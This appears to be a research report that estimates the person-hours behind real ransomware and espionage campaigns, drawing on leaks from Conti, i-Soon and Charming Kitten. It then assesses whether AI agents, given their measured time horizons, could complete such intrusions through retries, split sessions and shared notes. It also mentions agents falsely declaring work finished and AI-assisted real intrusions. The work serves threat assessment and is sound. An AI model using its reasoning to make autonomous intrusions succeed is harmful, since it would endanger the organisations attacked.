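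Attentive monitoring could take few hours even if it was common. Fifteen minutes every working day for 393 days comes to about 70 hours, or 0.7% of the elapsed time, so an estimate of the active share would barely change. But on each of about 280 days, somebody would need to know the victim well enough to notice a change. Checking once a month would require this on only 13 days, but defenders could begin an investigation and lock the attackers out between checks.

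## Labour that the victim's logs do not show

The attack on Ireland's health service took an estimated 73 hours of work inside the network. Somebody also had to write the ransomware, rent servers to control it, and study the stolen files. That additional work counts towards the campaign's person-hours but does not appear in the victim's logs.

### Work outside the network

Attack tools need frequent maintenance. Krebs on Security quotes a Conti manager telling a new tester to recheck the group's malware about every four hours, because Microsoft updated its antivirus software roughly that often. Servers take work too. In November 2021, another Conti employee asked for money to cover four new servers, three VPN subscriptions and 22 renewals. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* describes similar expense reports for the infrastructure of Charming Kitten, an Iranian state hacking group.

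Planning can also take up much of a campaign. More than 570 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for state agencies, were leaked in February 2024. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, describes how the company ran a campaign. Only the theft took place in the victim's systems. Before it, staff agreed the targets and goals with the client, drew up a plan, assembled a team, and chose or built their tools. Afterwards, they gave the client further technical support.

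Intruders may keep working on stolen data after the theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of i-Soon staff alleges that the company charged extra for analysing what it stole. In one case, i-Soon broke into the website of a New York newspaper opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese police later wanted to find the site's readers in China, so i-Soon gave them a spreadsheet of internet addresses. The newspaper's logs couldn't have shown this work, because i-Soon compiled the spreadsheet from records it had already taken.

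The timeline of a breached organisation does not include the attackers' failed attempts on other targets. According to the indictment, i-Soon sent fake login pages to more than 100 email accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got nothing. Successful break-ins can also be wasted effort. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes an i-Soon employee who told his boss that they had hacked a university on the client's list, and then learned that nobody had asked for it.

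### Dividing Conti's staff by its victims

One way to include all this work is to divide a group's total labour by its number of victims:

$$\text{person-hours per victim} = \frac{\text{staff} \times \text{hours per month}}{\text{victims per month}}$$

Conti is the best group for comparing staff with victims, because its leaked chats give staff numbers and its website listed victims. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of Conti's finances, reproduces a message in which a manager called mango listed five teams with 81 people and a monthly wage bill of $146,294. Krebs on Security reports that mango gave totals of 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July.

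The number of hours is less certain. Employees had a five-day week, and the new tester was told to work eight hours a day. That comes to 173 hours in an average month, so 160 hours is a reasonable estimate after allowing for holidays.

Secureworks' *GOLD ULRICK Continues Conti Operations Despite Public Disclosures* reports an average of 43 victims a month on Conti's website in 2021. According to Vumetric's *Conti effectively created an extortion-oriented IT company, says Group-IB* (2022), the security company Group-IB found that Conti compromised more than 40 companies in slightly over a month during one busy period.

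If 81 people each work 160 hours a month on 43 victims, they spend an average of about 300 person-hours per victim per month. The table shows how much this average depends on each input.

| Assumption | Staff | Hours per month | Victims per month | Person-hours per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 81 | 160 | 43 | 301 |
| Smaller staff | 62 | 160 | 43 | 231 |
| Longer hours | 81 | 200 | 43 | 377 |
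| Busiest month of 2021 | 81 | 160 | 95 | 136 |
| Twice as many victims as listed | 81 | 160 | 86 | 151 |
| Hacking teams added | 135 | 160 | 43 | 502 |
| Staff inferred from salary payments | 606 | 160 | 43 | 2,255 |

The victim count is probably too low. A Conti member claimed that the website listed only victims who hadn't paid, and that the group had compromised twice as many. Secureworks couldn't verify this but thought it reasonable to assume that the list was incomplete.

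The staff count is probably too low as well. Mango's teams seem to have handled mostly development and infrastructure, and Krebs describes the 62 employees as mainly low-level programmers and testers, so the starting estimate may leave out most of the people who broke into networks. It probably leaves out many negotiators too, since Check Point Research found that Conti paid them a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom instead of a salary. Conti had enough negotiators to occupy two offices in 2020.

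*Money Over Morals* reports 54 aliases on the chat server the hacking teams used, and the table counts these as 54 extra people. But the study's data summary lists 248 users for the same chat system. Neither number is a reliable headcount, because people joined, left and sometimes used several names.

The salary payments suggest a far larger group. Bitcoin addresses that the study linked to salaries received $21.9 million over the roughly 20 months the chats cover, or $1.1 million a month. At the average wage in mango's teams, about $1,800, that would pay for 606 people. This is almost certainly too many, because one senior manager's addresses alone received about $1.2 million and some addresses may have received money that wasn't wages. The payments are still a reason to doubt that 81 people did all the work.

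### Shared work and work for each victim

One of the Akira attacks took at most nine active hours, far fewer than even 136 person-hours. Some of the difference arises because person-hours count each person's time separately, and because paid hours include meetings, waiting and idle chat. Most of the remaining hours went on tools that Conti used against many victims, or on companies it never managed to extort.

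Much of this work would have increased little if Conti had attacked one more company. The testers, for example, would have rechecked the malware every four hours whether Conti attacked 20 companies in a month or 60. The extra work would have fallen mainly on the hackers, the people who researched the company and the negotiators.

Mango's list includes four people who gathered intelligence from public sources. If they spent all their time researching victims, they had about 15 hours for each of the 43. The 54 aliases on the hacking teams' server would add about 200 hours per victim if each belonged to a different full-time worker. That estimate falls to 100 hours if Conti had twice as many victims as it listed. The remaining 77 people on mango's list account for about 290 hours per victim, but most of that work was probably shared across victims.

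Shared work requires very little knowledge of any particular victim. Check Point Research describes a programmer who most likely wrote the control software for Trickbot, the malware that gave Conti much of its access. He didn't understand what the software was for, and his manager told him it was for analysing advertisements. He could have spent months on it without knowing that an intrusion was under way, so his hours don't measure how long an attacker must keep track of one.

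Attackers can also pay for shared work instead of doing it. When Conti split a ransom with an affiliate, it most often kept 20%, according to *Money Over Morals*. That cut paid for access to tools and support, though it also reflected the bargaining power of skilled intruders. An affiliate's own labour on a campaign could therefore be much less than 300 hours, even if the campaign's total labour was the same.

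### Timesheets and quotas at Charming Kitten

State hackers sometimes have to report the hours they work. In 2025 an unknown source published internal files from Charming Kitten, which belongs to the intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes monthly reports in which staff listed their hours and completed tasks, and forms that recorded when they entered and left the building. Managers set quotas and measured results such as the number of passwords stolen.

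The security company CloudSEK extracted monthly totals for several workers, ranging from 44 hours to more than 202. One penetration tester reported 44 hours in a month that included attacks on two Israeli websites, a campaign against more than 580 modems, and research on software flaws. The tester therefore spent an average of at most 22 hours on each website. A colleague reported 55 hours and worked on three named websites, an average of at most about 18 hours each.

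These are upper limits for the testers' own work, because both had other tasks that month. They are also weak evidence about months-long campaigns, since attacking a public website can be much simpler than exploring a large network. CloudSEK describes an intrusion into a Jordanian legal-services company in which the group copied at least 74 gigabytes and kept its access, but does not say how many hours the group worked on it.

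The records are more useful for showing how much work the victim's logs miss. One employee, who ran phishing campaigns and bought infrastructure, was at work for 180 hours in a month and reported 150 of them as operational. He compared more than 50 text-messaging services, prepared more than 120 social media posts, and bought SIM cards in several countries. If Conti's staff also spent five-sixths of their paid time on operational work, the starting estimate would fall from 301 hours per victim to about 250.

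DomainTools also describes a team that monitored compromised mailboxes, marked the valuable ones, and passed material to analysts. This is stronger evidence of attentive monitoring than most evidence in victims' timelines, because it shows that people were assigned to watch the mailboxes. It doesn't show how many mailboxes each person watched or how often they looked at each one.

The reported hours may be inflated, since staff with quotas have a reason to overstate how much they worked. In a later report, CloudSEK expresses high confidence that the leak is real, citing matching malware code and Bitcoin transactions, but warns that parts of it remain unverified.

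### What i-Soon's prices imply

No published account of the i-Soon leak gives the hours worked per target. BfV describes a company presentation that advertised more than 70 people in a research team, three penetration teams and a support team, which could run several campaigns at once. The number of campaigns is unknown, so the staff cannot be divided among them as was possible with Conti.

The company's prices can also be used to estimate labour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that i-Soon charged $55,000 to hack Vietnam's economy ministry. Many of its hackers earned less than $1,000 a month, according to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024). At $1,000 a month, the fee would pay for 55 months of work, or 8,800 hours. The true number must be far lower unless i-Soon lost money on the job, because the fee also had to cover managers,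 salespeople, equipment and profit.

Revenue per employee gives a more realistic estimate of the hours. According to the indictment, i-Soon had tens of millions of dollars in revenue in 2021 and sometimes had more than 100 employees. If revenue was $20 million and 100 people each worked 1,920 hours a year, i-Soon took in about $104 per hour of work. A $55,000 job would then pay for about 530 person-hours, or about 260 if revenue was $40 million. i-Soon also sold hacking software, which could bring in money with little extra work per sale, so a hacking job may have taken more hours than this method suggests.

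Prices are an unreliable guide to labour. The indictment alleges that i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked, and that it got into about 200 email accounts at an American religious organisation by compromising a mail server. At the lowest price, those inboxes would be worth $2 million, or more than 19,000 hours of labour at $104 an hour. Once the attackers controlled the server, getting into the accounts can't have taken nearly that long. The price probably reflected what a client would pay for the contents.

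### Experiments and RAND's classes

Researchers can measure attackers' labour more directly by inviting people to break into a system and recording what they do. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from such experiments in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*. In one experiment, described in the companion paper *Security intrusion process* (1997), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded their activity.

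Jonsson and Olovsson propose that attackers go through three phases. They rarely succeed while they are learning, succeed much more often while using standard attacks, and rarely succeed again once they have to invent new ones. During the standard phase, the times between successful breaches followed an exponential distribution. If the average time is $m$, the chance that the next breach takes longer than $t$ is

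$$P(T>t)=e^{-t/m}$$

If the average is ten hours, about 37% of breaches would take longer than that, and 5% would take more than 30 hours. The time already spent would not help predict when the next breach will come, so an attacker who had worked for eight hours without success would still need another ten on average.

A campaign should be more predictable than a single breach, because quick and slow steps partly cancel out. If a campaign needed ten such breaches in a row, all independent, the standard deviation of the total time would be about 32% of the average, compared with 100% for one breach. Real campaigns probably vary more, since one well-defended network can slow every step.

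The phases also suggest why experience has such a large effect on the labour an intrusion takes. A student has to learn before the first breach, while a professional group can spread its learning over hundreds of victims, and Conti's manuals were one way of doing this. But students attacking one university computer system in the 1990s are a poor basis for estimating how many hours a professional needs today.

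In a 2024 report for the think tank RAND on protecting AI models, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sort attack operations into five classes by the resources available to the attacker. The top class is roughly comparable to 1,000 leading experts spending years on one target, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to the resources of a state. Working full-time for two years, those experts would put in 3.84 million person-hours, more than 7,000 times the 530 hours estimated for the Vietnamese ministry. The full $1 billion would come to about $260 an hour.

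RAND's classes describe an attacker's capacity, not the labour that past intrusions took, because they are meant to help defenders decide what they need to withstand. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also uses five levels of attacker capacity, in its case to plan the protection of research ideas. Neither scale is evidence that a typical state intrusion takes hundreds of people. Most state hacking that has leaked looks more like the work of a busy office with many targets.

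### An estimate for a ransomware campaign

Combining these pieces gives rough totals for an eight-week ransomware campaign like the one against Ireland's health service. "Measured" here means counted from records, even if the records are imperfect.

| Input, in hours unless stated | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active operator time | 20 | 70 | 220 | Active dates measured, hours per day assumed |
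| Operators working at once (people) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Assumed |
| Research and negotiation | 10 | 30 | 100 | Assumed, with the size of Conti's research team as a guide |
| Failed attempts on other victims | 8 | 40 | 80 | Number of failures measured, hours assumed |
| Share of tools and support | 115 | 290 | 610 | Staff and listed victims measured, hours assumed |
| Total person-hours, rounded | 150 | 500 | 1,450 | – |

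Each total is the active operator time multiplied by the number of operators, plus the other work. In the central case, this is 70 × 2 + 30 + 40 + 290 = 500.

The allowance for failures is based on Black Basta, whose members shared profiles of at least 368 companies. About 42 of these became confirmed victims, leaving roughly eight companies without a confirmed attack for each victim. The table assumes that members spent one, five or ten hours on each company without a confirmed attack, though they may have spent only minutes on many of them.

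The low case for tools and support uses 62 staff and 86 victims a month. The central case uses 43 victims a month and the 77 people on mango's list who weren't gathering intelligence. The high case uses all 81 people on the list, adds the 50 programmers whom Krebs on Security attributes to the allied malware operation Emotet, and assumes everyone worked 200 hours a month.

Excluding shared tools and support, the central estimate is 210 person-hours. The estimate based on the 54 aliases on Conti's hacking server is almost the same, at about 200. The agreement is partly luck, because the number of hackers is very uncertain and the Irish attack, which spread to several hospitals, was probably harder than Conti's average attack.

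### An estimate for an espionage campaign

There is much less evidence for an espionage estimate. The estimate below is for a campaign lasting 393 days, the average dwell time in Mandiant's BRICKSTORM cases.

| Input, in hours unless stated | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and exploration | 15 | 55 | 220 | Borrowed from criminal campaigns |
| Return visits | 7 | 110 | 280 | Assumed |
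| Active operator time | 22 | 165 | 500 | Sum of the two rows above |
| Operators working at once (people) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Reading stolen material | 56 | 450 | 2,080 | Assumed |
| Tools, planning and failed attempts | 30 | 300 | 2,900 | Assumed |
| Total person-hours, rounded | 110 | 900 | 6,000 | – |

The low and central figures for entry and exploration come from the Lunar Spider intrusion, and the high figure comes from the Irish attack. Return visits take half an hour a month in the low case, two hours a week in the central case and an hour every working day in the high case. Someone reads the stolen material for an hour a week in the low case, a day a week in the central case and full-time in the high case.

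The low case assumes that the group already has nearly all the tools it needs. The central case assumes that the group does about as much support work for this attack as Conti did for one victim, and the high case assumes that three developers spend six months on malware for this victim alone.

The central estimate of 165 active hours is 1.7% of the elapsed time. Total labour, about 900 person-hours, is a little under half of one person's working hours over the 13 months. This is more than the 260 to 530 hours implied by i-Soon's price for the Vietnamese ministry, but the difference is plausible if that job was shorter. Even the high estimate is below the 8,800 hours of work that the fee could have bought in wages.

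The high estimate for espionage is more than 50 times the low one, compared with about ten times for ransomware. Most of the espionage range comes from reading and tool-building, the inputs with the least evidence. In the high case, five-sixths of the work happens outside the victim's network. Charming Kitten's monthly reports might narrow the range because they list hours alongside tasks. If an analyst could match the two for one long intrusion, the result would be much better evidence than these assumptions.

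## What an attacker must carry from one session to the next

An intrusion stops and starts, and each session depends on what the attackers kept from earlier ones. The attack on Ireland's health service took an estimated 73 hours of hands-on work, and a 13-month espionage campaign might take about 165. These figures can be compared with an AI system's time horizon, which is also measured in skilled people's working time, but the tasks used to measure time horizons start from nothing and run until the work is done.

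### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known time horizons. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

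In clarifications that METR (2026) published in January, a researcher who worked on the original study describes an AI's horizon as the amount of serial human labour the AI can replace with a 50% success rate. This differs from how long the AI can work alone, because agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent with a 20-hour horizon might complete a task that takes a person 20 hours in an afternoon.

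METR distinguishes long tasks from large collections of short ones. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

An intrusion contains both kinds of work. The attackers in Ireland entered seven hospitals in five days, and failing at one would not necessarily have kept them out of the next, so that part of the intrusion looks like a shorter task repeated seven times. Learning how the health service's own network was organized was probably more like debugging.

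METR's estimates rose quickly in 2026 and became less certain. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Part of the problem was that METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

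METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

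### Horizons for hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons only for hacking in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system. It focuses on an 80% success rate, which gives a shorter horizon than METR's 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months it had estimated in November 2025. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

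The test was also almost too easy to measure those two models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

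These results are a lower bound on what the models can do, but they don't show how quickly success rates would fall on tasks longer than 12 hours. Even the low estimate for the Irish attack, 19 hours, exceeds the longest task.

### Why the unit matters

Estimating an AI's chances on a longer task requires an assumption about how failure builds up. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If half of its attempts survive the first 20 hours, half of those survive the next 20, and so on:

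$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $T$ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 50% chance becomes 25%. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and a campaign needs 80 hours of work. The chance of success is $2^{-80/20} = 2^{-4}$, or about 6%. If the campaign lasts 57 days and every hour of that time is counted as work, the total is 1,368 hours and the chance falls to $2^{-68.4}$, or roughly one in 400 billion billion. The agent then looks incapable mainly because the calculation counts nights, weekends and waiting as work.

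The same mistake can distort a forecast. For the Irish attack, elapsed hours exceed active hours by just over four doublings. If the time horizon of AI doubles every 3.6 months, a forecaster who used elapsed hours would predict a date about 15 months too late for AI to reach the required horizon.

A 6% chance isn't reassuring for defenders, because a criminal who tried 16 similar victims would expect to succeed against one of them.

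### Splitting the work and trying again

Dividing the 80 hours into four sessions doesn't help by itself. Each 20-hour session has a 50% chance of success, so the chance that all four succeed is still 6%.

Retrying failed sessions greatly improves the agent's odds. If it can try each session twice, it fails a session only when both attempts fail, which happens a quarter of the time. Its chance of completing all four sessions is then 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Shorter sessions improve the odds further because each failure wastes less work.

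| Sessions | Hours in each | No retries | One retry per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 6% | 12% |
| 4 | 20 | 6% | 32% |
| 16 | 5 | 6% | 66% |
| 80 | 1 | 6% | 91% |

The last column assumes that the agent always notices a failure by the end of the session. Some failures are obvious, such as a password that doesn't work, but an agent that wrongly decides a server holds nothing of interest will end the session believing it has succeeded.

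If the agent detects only half of its failures, each 20-hour session succeeds 62.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing all four sessions falls from 32% to 15%. If it detects none of them, the chance falls back to 6%.

The agent also has to be able to recover from a failed session. An intruder can't undo an alarm the way a software developer can usually go back to an earlier version of their code. If the failure leads the victim to change every password, the second attempt will be harder than the first, or impossible.

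Finally, the calculation assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, but METR's results suggest that it often isn't. On tasks close to its horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where a retry helps.

Suppose the four sessions follow the same pattern, with even odds in the mixed group. One attempt still succeeds half the time, but a second attempt raises this only to 58%, compared with 75% if the attempts were independent. The chance of finishing the campaign is then about 12% instead of 32%. Trying a different approach or handing the session to a different model might help more than repeating the same attempt.

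### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later conclusion that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on. That would make long campaigns easier than the formula implies.

One way to allow for a falling rate is the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter $k$ to Ord's formula:

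$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

A value of 1 gives the constant rate, and lower values mean the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao cites an estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. METR fits a logistic curve, which also falls more slowly at long durations. The table applies each curve to an agent with a 20-hour horizon. The logistic row assumes the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

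| Curve | Success at 80 hours | Success at 1,368 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 6% | Practically zero |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 9% | Practically zero |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 20% | 0.02% |
| Logistic | 20% | 1.4% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 | 31% | 4% |

All five curves match at 20 hours but differ fivefold at 80 hours and by many orders of magnitude at 1,368 hours. The 6% is therefore a cautious estimate if the failure rate does fall.

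The failure rate may not fall, however. Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't settle the question, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, half of all tasks might be easy, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and half hard, with a horizon of 10 hours. If the agent's failure rate were constant within each group, it would succeed on average at 48% of 20-hour tasks and 13% of 80-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 48% at 20 hours would give only 5% at 80 hours. The average success rate falls more slowly than that because nearly all of the successes on long tasks come from the easy group.

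Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs of an agent on the same task, in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter, so the result suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. This inference also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than they would be as a separate task.

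Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments, in which two openly available models worked through a list of steps that a program could check. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate even on the first ones, which hadn't changed. The longer lists in the instructions seemed to be the largest cause.

These tasks were artificial, but if the first 20 hours of a real campaign are also harder inside an 80-hour assignment than on their own, an agent that attempted the whole campaign in one session would succeed less often than the 6% Ord calculated. Dividing the work into sessions could then help even without retries, provided each session began with only the information it needed.

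The horizon is also uncertain. METR (2026) found in March that reasonable alternative curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. That would cut a 20-hour horizon to 13 hours and the chance of finishing the 80-hour campaign to 1.4%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a constant failure rate, this would put the chance between 0.2% and 30%. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

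Equal percentage increases in a horizon aren't equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, but Ord's formula treats both as the same tenfold increase.

### Tidy tasks and messy networks

An agent may also do worse on real work than on test tasks with clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch's standard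 for employees.

A gap that large would make a long intrusion infeasible, since dividing a 20-hour horizon by 33 leaves 36 minutes, less than 1% of an 80-hour campaign. The gap is probably smaller for intrusions, because much of the work has a clear result, such as whether a login succeeds. AI systems have already completed attacks on whole simulated networks. But judging which of a company's files would hurt it most, or whether an administrator has become suspicious, is closer to the work on which the models fell short.

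Real work also depends on context. METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them, and thinks of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project. An AI agent that starts the fourth week of an intrusion with no memory is a newcomer, and has to relearn what a human operator would already know by then or find it in notes.

### What has to survive a gap

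An attacker returning to a network after two weeks needs five kinds of information.

| Information | How easy it is to write down | What can go wrong during a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Easy | A later session interprets it differently |
| A map of the network | Mostly easy | Administrators move or replace machines |
| Accounts and what each one can reach | Easy | Passwords change and logins expire |
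| What the attacker has already tried | Easy, if someone records the failures | The attacker repeats them |
| What to leave alone, and why | The rule is easy, the reasons are harder | A newcomer ignores a rule that seems pointless |

Storing these facts is relatively easy. The attackers in Ireland compromised about 180 machines. A 20-word note on each would come to 3,600 words, or perhaps 5,000 tokens. That is 0.2% of the 2.5 million tokens AISI allows a model for one hacking task.

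Deciding what belongs in the notes is harder, because a detail that looks trivial now can matter much later. The negotiator in the Ascension case could work from a short summary, but an operator who is still exploring a network doesn't know what they will need in the next session. A complete record avoids that problem, but somebody has to find the important line in it, and Zhao's results suggest that longer instructions can cause mistakes.

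Suspicions and half-formed ideas are easy to lose too. An operator may suspect that a server is a trap without being able to say why, and may never write that down. A person who comes back after two weeks might still remember the suspicion, but a new agent with only the notes wouldn't know about it.

Notes also go out of date. Suppose a plan depends on five facts, each with a 1% chance per day of becoming false. After the 14-day gap in the Lunar Spider intrusion, there is a 49% chance that all five are still true. After the 36 quiet days in Ireland, the chance is 16%. An agent that trusts its notes completely is more likely to fail than one that checks them before acting, though checking takes some time and may create new signs for defenders to notice.

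### Agents that work from notes

Software companies have tested this way of working more openly than attackers have. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes coding agents that work in sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Left to themselves, the agents tended to attempt too much at once and run out of space in their context window halfway through, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later sessions sometimes saw that much of the work was finished and declared the whole project complete.

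In Anthropic's solution, the agent in the first session writes a detailed list of the features the program needs, all marked as unfinished. In each later session, the agent reads the list and a progress log, works on one feature, tests it, and updates the log before stopping. The list prevents an agent from quietly redefining the goal, because the agent in the next session can see what remains.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini (2026) used a similar approach on a larger scale. Sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into software a computer can run) in nearly 2,000 sessions over about two weeks. Each agent began with no context and spent considerable time getting oriented, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project. No agent had to work through a long session or remember much. Towards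 the end, though, new features often broke existing ones.

The compiler is strong evidence that a series of short sessions can add up to a long project. But the agents had tests that revealed errors immediately, they could always return to an earlier version, and nobody else changed the code between sessions. An intruder has none of those advantages, so the same method would probably work less well inside a victim's network.

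*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether AI agents stay coherent over longer periods by having them run a simulated vending machine business. The agents ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each decision was simple, and the agents had tools for storing notes. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some then fixated on irrelevant problems and rarely recovered.

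The failures showed no clear link to when an agent's context window filled up, so running out of memory didn't seem to be the cause. Several began when an agent formed a small false belief, such as that a delivery had already arrived, and acted on it. An intruder's agent could make the same kind of mistake by wrongly concluding that defenders had found it.

Models soon became better at this. Later in 2025, the company behind the test released a version that lasted a simulated year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro started with $500 and finished with an average of about $5,500. A simulated year takes less than a year to run, and running a vending machine involves many similar decisions in which a bad week does little harm. The result shows that an agent can pursue a simple goal for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about a campaign in which one mistake in March can ruin the work done in May.

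### How notes change the demand

Notes probably reduce the coherence an attacker needs, because attackers can keep the goal in its original wording, record which accounts work, and have software test those accounts before each session.

Reading the notes and catching up for half an hour at the start of each of ten sessions adds five hours to a 40-hour campaign, or about 13%. At two hours per session, it would add 50% and take up a third of the agent's total time.

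The main argument against relying on notes is that errors in them can go unnoticed. If an agent wrongly records in its second session that a server is unimportant, it may accept this in every later session, because it has only the notes to go on. Human teams are partly protected because a colleague may remember things differently, but several agents reading the same file will probably repeat the error.

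The goal can drift in a similar way. An agent told to find documents about a merger may write in its notes that it is "collecting finance files", and its successor may then spend a week on payroll. Keeping the original instruction beside the notes should prevent the simplest cases. This helps less when the goal should change, such as when the merger falls through and an agent has to decide what its employer would want instead.

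Both arguments are probably right about different parts of a campaign. Notes work well when an attacker in a later session needs a few facts that are easy to check, but badly when a decision depends on a long series of earlier judgements that are hard to check.

### Counting dependent decisions

This suggests a better measure of difficulty than elapsed time or active hours: the number of decisions in the longest chain where each decision depends on the one before. A decision depends on an earlier one if the right choice would change with what the attacker did or learned at that earlier point.

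Time spent waiting, such as the 36 quiet days in Ireland or the ten-hour data transfer in the Lunar Spider case, lengthens this chain only if someone has to make a choice during that time.

In the invented campaign with 30 real decisions, the chance of success depends on how those decisions are arranged. Suppose the agent gets each decision right 98% of the time and can't correct mistakes. If all 30 form one chain, it succeeds 55% of the time. If they form five separate routes of six decisions each, each route succeeds 89% of the time. An attacker who needs only one route is almost certain to succeed, as long as the routes don't fail for the same reason, but one who needs all five still succeeds only 55% of the time.

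To calculate the chance of success, an analyst therefore needs to know how many chains have to succeed and how often the attacker catches an error before building on it, as well as the length of the longest chain. Coherence is hard to maintain over a long chain because something that happened many steps earlier can make a late decision wrong.

The Lunar Spider intrusion is a rough example. If the operators used the administrator's password they found on day 3 to reach the servers that held the files they copied on day 20, the chain has at least four links: finding the password, reaching the servers, choosing the files and copying them. The two-week gap came before the last link, while the long gap in Ireland came before most of the chain.

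Volt Typhoon may be the clearest case of a long campaign with a short chain of dependent steps. Its operators returned to some networks for years to check that their access still worked. If each visit depended only on the accounts from the previous one, an agent would need to keep only a list of accounts and a schedule of visits. The chain would be longer if the operators were also revising a plan for disrupting the victim's services.

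The main weakness of counting decisions is that the total depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. "Reaching the servers" could be one decision or 40. A workable rule would be to count a choice only if a competent operator could reasonably have chosen differently and the choice depends on something specific to this victim. Following the next line of a manual wouldn't count. Two analysts could still disagree, so they would need to count the same case separately and compare results.

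Researchers could use a simulated network to test directly whether an attacker's later decisions depend on earlier findings. They would save an agent's notes partway through an attack, remove one finding, and let a fresh agent continue. If the new agent did just as well without rediscovering the finding, the later decisions didn't depend on it. Replacing the agent at different points would also show where hand-offs disrupt the attack most.

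## What AI-run intrusions show about duration

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attackers or defenders. An AI agent attacking one spends nearly all of its time working, because it doesn't have to wait for a buyer, for nightfall or for an administrator to log in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used ranges to test agents on intrusions that would take a human expert days of work. Agents have also done much of the work in two real intrusions, an espionage campaign in 2025 and a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

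### The Last Ones

The AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network. According to the institute, it has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, and the attack starts at the point of first access. The agent has to complete 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network.

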